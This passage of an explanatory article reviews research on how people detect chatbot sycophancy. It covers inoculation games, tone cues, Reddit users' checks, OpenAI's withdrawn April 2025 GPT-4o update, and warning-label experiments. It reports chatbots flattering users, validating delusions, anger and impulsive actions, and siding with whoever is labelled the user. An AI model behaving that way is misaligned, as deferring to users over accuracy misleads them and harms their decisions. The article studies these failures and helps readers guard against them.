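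People who have played *Bad News* may rate false headlines as less believable because they have learned to spot them, or because the game has made them suspicious of all headlines. To separate these explanations, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*, in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (2023). They treated each point on the rating scale in turn as the cut-off for calling a headline true, and plotted the share of true headlines above it against the share of false headlines above it. The area under the curve is the chance that someone rates a random true headline higher than a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

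When the true and false headlines were comparable, the games did not improve this figure, but players became more inclined to call headlines false, including true ones. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that this can be worse than believing some false news. Someone who rejects sound evidence for a vaccine may do more harm than someone who believes that phone masts cause COVID-19.

*Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) lists the size of these effects in earlier experiments. In one by Maertens and colleagues, with 118 participants, players' readiness to call headlines false rose by 1.40 (Cohen's d), while their ability to tell true from false changed by 0.12, which was not statistically significant. The control group's readiness to call headlines false also rose, by 0.55, so the game was not the only cause of the suspicion.

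Researchers who had worked on the game responded first with a fix and later with a rebuttal. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) added an exercise to the end of the game. In one version, players rated a headline and then learned whether they had been right and which manipulation technique, if any, it used. Across six experiments, players who received feedback were better at telling true news from false than those who didn't. In the first two experiments, they were better at recognising both real news and misinformation. In the other four, the improvement came mainly from recognising real news.

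In the largest of these experiments, with 2,558 people, Seabrooke and colleagues found that discrimination improved by only 0.06, far below the usual threshold for a small effect. Players' readiness to call headlines false rose by 0.16 with feedback and 0.35 without it. Feedback may therefore have limited suspicion more than it improved discrimination.

*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) rebutted this by reanalysing 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Inoculation games and videos both helped people tell misinformation from real information without making them more suspicious overall. An earlier review of 42 studies, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), also favoured inoculation, finding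 that it lowered the perceived credibility of misinformation by 0.36 and raised that of real information by 0.20.

Seabrooke and colleagues attribute some of their disagreement with Lu and colleagues to the choice of studies, since Lu and colleagues' review covered more than games. They say that, for the studies both teams analysed, Lu and colleagues also found that inoculation mostly made real news less credible.

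Seabrooke and colleagues' own experiment did not fully support either side. In an earlier study of 1,002 people in India, the game *Bad News* had clearly improved discrimination between true and false headlines (0.45), but everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, and the second set may have been easier. In Seabrooke and colleagues' experiment, 150 Indian participants played the game, and about half saw the two sets in reverse order. The chance of ranking a true headline above a false one was 73% before the game and 72% after it, and participants did not become significantly more suspicious. The test was small, with two true headlines in each set and no control group.

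Teaching people about manipulation may therefore make them doubt true information, but it doesn't have to. Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that *Bad News* doesn't help players tell true news from false partly because it teaches them little about recognising true news, and partly because reputable newspapers also use some of the techniques it covers, such as polarised coverage. Similarly, effusiveness is a weak sign of sycophancy because honest replies can be effusive too.

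### When a cheerful tone is the warning

Three of the 24 students that Bo and colleagues interviewed said they already associated an upbeat, agreeable tone in everyday chatbots with poor answers and took it as a sign that the chatbot might be making things up. One said that a chatbot's agreement made them take its answers "with a grain of salt" and that they would prefer it to be rude.

None of the three identified the sycophantic chatbot in the experiment. One noticed only a difference in formatting, and the other two noticed no difference. The two chatbots were meant to sound alike, so the students' rule had little chance of working. But their experience shows that a person can be suspicious of flattery in general and still miss plain agreement.

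Two other students found a positive tone encouraging. One said it helped to build rapport. The other thought the less sycophantic chatbot was "more like a scientist" and GPT-4o was friendlier. This second student ignored the less sycophantic chatbot's correct diagnosis of overfitting and rated it unreliable. The chatbot's manner may have played no part in this, because the student still believed the diagnosis was wrong, but the student clearly undertrusted an accurate answer that contained no flattery.

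These comments describe what students say they do, and Bo and colleagues caution that people's stated preferences don't always match their behaviour.

None of the AI experiments discussed so far gave people the same correct factual answer in a flattering tone and a plain one, then asked whether they believed it. Cheng and colleagues came closest, with friendly replies that told people they were in the wrong. The friendly tone made no significant difference to how people judged themselves. This suggests that warmth doesn't make people reject an accurate verdict, but friendliness is not the same as flattery. Lee's trivia players became less willing to follow a computer's suggestions when it praised them, but that computer was much simpler than a chatbot, and the players knew it might be wrong.

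A direct test could have people ask a chatbot factual questions and say which answer they expect. The chatbot would then give a correct or incorrect answer, in a flattering or plain tone, and people would rate how likely it was to be right. If flattery lowered their confidence in correct and incorrect answers equally, it would have made them more suspicious but no better at telling them apart. The test would need over 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as that of news about misinformation, which lowered Americans' belief in true statements by about a fifth of the typical spread in ratings.

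### The price of rejecting every effusive reply

Even a user who knew exactly how tone and accuracy were related might be better off ignoring tone. Of the 100 invented replies, 70 are accurate, so a user who accepts them all is right 70% of the time. If the user rejects every effusive reply, 82% of the replies they accept are accurate, but they also discard 28 accurate replies to avoid 21 inaccurate ones.

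Whether that is worthwhile depends on G, the harm from rejecting a good answer, and B, the harm from accepting a bad one.

| Rule | Good answers lost | Bad answers accepted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 30 | 30B |
| Reject effusive replies | 28 | 9 | 28G + 9B |
| Reject everything | 70 | 0 | 70G |

Rejecting effusive replies avoids 21 bad answers but loses 28 good ones, so it is better than accepting everything only if a bad answer does over a third more harm than losing a good one. Rejecting the plain replies too would avoid nine more bad answers but lose 42 more good ones, so the user does better to reject everything only if a bad answer does more than about 4.7 times as much harm (42 divided by 9) as losing a good one.

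Going by tone is therefore the best of the three rules only when mistakes are moderately serious. Someone choosing a name for a boat loses little by accepting a poor suggestion and can ignore the gushing tone. The cook could end up in hospital by eating unsafe stew but would waste only a dinner by throwing out safe stew, so the cook shouldn't rely on the chatbot's approval, whatever its tone.

If the developer trains the chatbot to be less effusive, as in the earlier example, only seven of the 70 accurate replies and six of the 30 wrong ones are effusive. A user who rejects effusive replies then loses few accurate answers but still accepts 24 wrong ones. Of the replies the user accepts, 72% are accurate, compared with 70% of all replies.

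Rejecting effusive replies is hardest to justify when sycophancy is rare. Suppose only ten of the 100 replies are sycophantic and wrong, and the chatbot is still effusive in 70% of the wrong replies and 40% of the accurate ones. A user who follows this rule loses 36 good answers to avoid seven bad ones, which is worthwhile only if accepting a bad answer does more than five times as much harm as losing a good one.

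## What can users check besides tone, and do warnings help?

Besides judging tone, users can test a chatbot on something they already know, consult another source, or ask the same question in a different way. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines how people on Reddit say they recognise sycophancy in ChatGPT.

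### What Reddit users look for

The researchers searched r/ChatGPT, a forum with 11.2 million members, for posts from July to December 2025. Many people describe sycophancy without using the word, so the researchers used software to extract terms from research papers and kept the 73 closest in meaning to "sycophancy". These included "flattery" and "compliments", but also "letter" and "preprint". The search produced 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from 54,014 users. The researchers read the posts and comments, set aside the irrelevant ones, and grouped 138 initial codes (short labels for what people described) into themes.

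Users described four kinds of sign. Only one is a matter of tone, namely superlative praise such as "Absolutely phenomenal question", sometimes followed by an eager offer of more help.

Other users relied on what they already knew. One, who was planning a start-up with ChatGPT, deliberately proposed bad business ideas, and it supported all of them. Some compared ChatGPT's answers with those of other chatbots, search engines or books. Others noticed that it contradicted itself when they reworded questions on subjects such as dental care and car problems.

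Deliberately proposing a bad idea is a good test because the user knows what an honest reply would be. The test shows a chatbot's general tendency, but not whether its next answer will be sycophantic. Comparing chatbots is less conclusive, since two chatbots can share a fault, and the harsher one isn't necessarily right. The start-up planner switched to the chatbot Grok partly because it had called an offensive joke rude. The planner took this bluntness as a sign of honesty, and so was still judging by tone.

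These posts can't show how many people detect sycophancy, because people who didn't notice it wouldn't have posted about it. The search terms skewed the sample further towards people who could name the problem. Noshin and colleagues also acknowledge that Reddit's users are younger, more Western and more comfortable with technology than most people. The researchers had people's descriptions rather than the full conversations, so they couldn't tell correct detections from false alarms.

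Some users noticed the sycophancy only later. In *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026), which uses the same collection of posts, one person recalls asking ChatGPT about a conflict with a colleague. ChatGPT called their feelings completely justified and praised their bravery in raising the issue. The person later decided that they had read too much into the colleague's behaviour and that following the advice would have escalated an imaginary conflict.

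Another user lost confidence in their project and abandoned it after learning what other people had discovered about ChatGPT's flattery. "I can't tell what's real anymore," they wrote. They knew the praise was unreliable but not which parts of it, if any, they had deserved.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. It withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gave more detail.

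The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including changes to how the model used feedback and memory. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores that determine which replies training encourages. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good before release, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI released the new version because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

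After the release, VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described widespread reports that ChatGPT had become excessively flattering and was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one person complained that the model called users brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

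Most users may not have noticed the sycophancy, despite the public outcry. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even one in 10,000 complaining would have produced 50,000 complaints. Users in the favourable trial may have noticed it and still liked the model, because people can enjoy flattery they recognise. Existing users also had an advantage over new ones, since they could compare the model with how it had behaved a week earlier.

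The episode shows that at least some people notice extravagant sycophancy. Users don't need specialist knowledge to doubt a chatbot that calls them divine. Some complaints were about the positions the model took, but support for an obvious delusion is also easy to recognise for people who don't share it. OpenAI reported that the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. An angry user might well find a reply that shares their anger reasonable.

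Tone helped the expert testers, who knew the earlier model well. Their unease about the new model's style was a better warning than the automated tests or the trial users' ratings, and OpenAI says it should have paid closer attention. But the testers noticed that something had changed without identifying it as sycophancy.

Comparisons from memory can also mislead. A Reddit user quoted by Noshin and colleagues remembered the April version of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as sycophantic. OpenAI reported the opposite for the last week of April, although the user may have meant an earlier version.

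### Asking again from the other side

A more reliable comparison is between two answers from the same model. Sycophancy depends on what the chatbot would have told someone with a different view, and the cook can get a rough idea of that by asking again:

1. Open a new chat, with any memory of earlier conversations switched off.
2. Ask from the opposite side: "My flatmate wants to boil a chicken stew that sat out overnight and then eat it. I think it would still be unsafe. Am I right?"
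3. In another new chat, ask about a stranger without suggesting an answer: "Someone left a chicken stew out for ten hours. Would ten minutes of boiling make it safe to eat?"
4. Compare the verdicts and ignore how friendly the replies sound.

A new chat matters because earlier conversation can make a model more sycophantic, as the title of *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) indicates. The answer to the neutral question is usually the best guide to what the model would say without a hint. In *Ask don't tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues found that models are less sycophantic when users ask questions than when they make statements, and more sycophantic when users write in the first person.

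If the chatbot tells the cook that the stew will be safe and tells the worried flatmate that it won't, one of those answers must be wrong. The cook can see this without knowing anything about bacterial toxins, but still has to find out which answer is right, for example from a food-safety agency. If the chatbot says "safe" every time, the cook has found no deference, but the chatbot may still be wrong that boiling makes the stew safe.

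Quarrels are harder to retell from the other side because people seldom describe that side as persuasively as their own. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem in a test of two models. They wrote both parties' accounts of 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about washing up, and always gave the model both. They changed only the order of the accounts and which one was labelled "my side" and which "their side".

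On average, the label multiplied the odds that GPT-4.1 would side with a given party by more than 11,000 (9.34 on a logarithmic scale). This exaggerates how often the verdict would flip, because a model that has to answer in one word may put nearly all the probability on one answer either way. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, favoured the user in all 60 disputes, while GPT-4.1 was biased against the user in a minority of them.

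A user can write both accounts as fairly as possible and call the people Person D and Person Q, as Christian and Mazor did to hide who the user was. Telling the chatbot to be impartial is not a good substitute. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic, it became biased against the user. Telling it to ignore which party was the user reduced the bias towards the user but did not remove it.

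Users should also do the comparison themselves rather than ask the chatbot to reconcile the answers. When the researchers showed GPT-4.1 the verdict of a copy that didn't know who the user was, GPT-4.1 accepted the verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% of the time when it didn't.

Newer models may fail this check less often. The three models that Isley and colleagues tested in 2026 gave similar verdicts whether or not the story was the user's own. But the ordinary version of GPT-5.4-mini that Naveed and Fain tested still told both sides they were not at fault in about a quarter of disputes. Comparing opposite accounts also helped distinguish Naveed and Fain's two sycophantic versions from each other, while measuring the amount of validation did not.

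### What a changed answer proves

A chatbot may also change its answer by chance, so a change is stronger evidence of sycophancy if the chatbot answers consistently when nobody gives it a hint.

Suppose a user thinks there is a 30% chance that the chatbot is deferring to them. They ask a question twice, once from each side, and the chatbot agrees with them both times. Assume that a deferential chatbot agrees with whichever side the user takes 80% of the time. On a clear question, assume that an independent chatbot's usual answer favours one side, and that it gives that answer 90% of the time. On a borderline question, assume that it favours each side half the time.

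| | Clear question | Borderline question |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an independent chatbot agrees with both askers | 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% | 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% |
| Chance that a deferential chatbot does | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% |
| How many times likelier if it is deferential | 7.1 | 2.6 |
| User's estimate that it is deferring, up from 30% | 75% | 52% |

The same result is much weaker evidence when the question is borderline, but repeating both versions in new chats helps. If the chatbot agreed with both askers again, the estimate for the borderline question would rise from 52% to about 74%. If it disagreed with both, that would suggest inconsistency or a bias against users, not sycophancy.

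An honest answer may also change because the question contains different information. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) describes separating sycophantic changes from rational responses to new evidence as a central difficulty in studying sycophancy.

A good comparison of answers to two versions of a question removes the user's hopes and opinions from one version but keeps the facts. One of the Reddit users left out a relevant fact. They recommended asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas, instead of saying that they felt unwell after eating one and asking whether bananas are an allergen, and they found the answer to the neutral question more balanced. But that symptom is relevant to whether someone has an allergy, so an honest adviser should answer the two questions differently.

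The check takes a few minutes, and a plain, agreeable reply gives people little reason to do it. They would do better to check whenever a mistake would have serious consequences than to wait until a reply seems suspicious.

### Labels that lower trust but not influence

A warning could give users a reason for doubt that they otherwise lack. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings with 2,610 people who each talked to a chatbot about a conflict from their own life. The chatbot was always GPT-4o, instructed to treat the person's actions as reasonable and justified.

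One group saw no label. The other three saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation. A banner stating only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. The second banner added the warning "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The third included the same warning and a statement that such behavior had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The table shows the effects of the two sycophancy warnings as Cohen's d, compared with no label. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

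| | Warning | Warning with harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18* | −0.16* |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11* | −0.11* |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11* | −0.11* |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15* | −0.11* |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less but did not reliably make them less sure they were right. The warnings also did not change how understood and cared for people felt, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may influence people through those feelings. People may also believe that flattery affects others more than it affects them.

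The researchers planned to conclude that a warning had no meaningful effect only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15 or more. The results did not rule out a reduction of about 0.2 in people's belief that they were right, so the warnings may have helped a little, but a large benefit is unlikely.

Users had good reason to trust this chatbot less, because it always took their side. But the experiment can't show whether the warnings helped users tell a sycophantic chatbot from an honest one, because nobody saw the warnings on an honest chatbot. They may lower trust in any chatbot, much as warnings about misinformation have often reduced belief in true news. A permanent banner also doesn't help users decide which replies to doubt.

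Ibrahim and colleagues cite a similar result from Marvel and Ju (2026), who found that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic chatbots cause in political discussions.

Warnings can reduce political persuasion by chatbots, which is a different kind of influence from sycophancy. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot instructed to change their political views. A brief warning that chatbots can be instructed to persuade people, and may present facts selectively, reduced belief change by 48%. It did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI in general. The researchers did not test whether the warning helped participants tell misleading chatbots from honest ones, so warned participants might have resisted an honest chatbot's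 good arguments too.

Someone who doubts a persuasive chatbot can fall back on what they thought before. But a sycophantic chatbot reinforces what they already thought, so discounting its reply still leaves them with that belief.

A warning may not be enough even for a perfectly rational user. PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds* describes a simulation by Kartik Chandra and colleagues in which agreeable chatbots led simulated users of this kind to confident false beliefs. Neither warning the users nor restricting the chatbots to facts solved the problem.

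### Teaching people to ask differently

Lessons can go further than labels by teaching people what to do. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people with little experience of chatbots ranked items by their usefulness in imaginary survival situations, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o, and then submitted a final version. They did this twice before a lesson and twice after it.

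All participants watched a video that introduced AI and its sycophantic tendencies. One group then learned general tips for writing clear prompts, while the other learned to watch for unearned agreement, leave their own assumptions out of prompts, and ask for criticism and evidence.

After the second lesson, the odds that GPT-4o would put a wrong item in exactly the same position as the user had were about three-quarters lower than after the general lesson. But the chatbot still included just as many of the users' wrong items in its advice, and neither group's final rankings became significantly more accurate. The researchers did not measure trust or ask participants to identify sycophantic replies, so any benefit came from better prompts rather than a demonstrated improvement in detection. With only 60 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy.

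More detailed instructions can help more, at least on factual questions. The system prompt that Naveed and Fain wrote for their objective version made the model much better at keeping correct answers under pressure, but only slightly less likely to tell both sides of a moral dispute that they were not at fault. Ordinary users might not write equally effective instructions.
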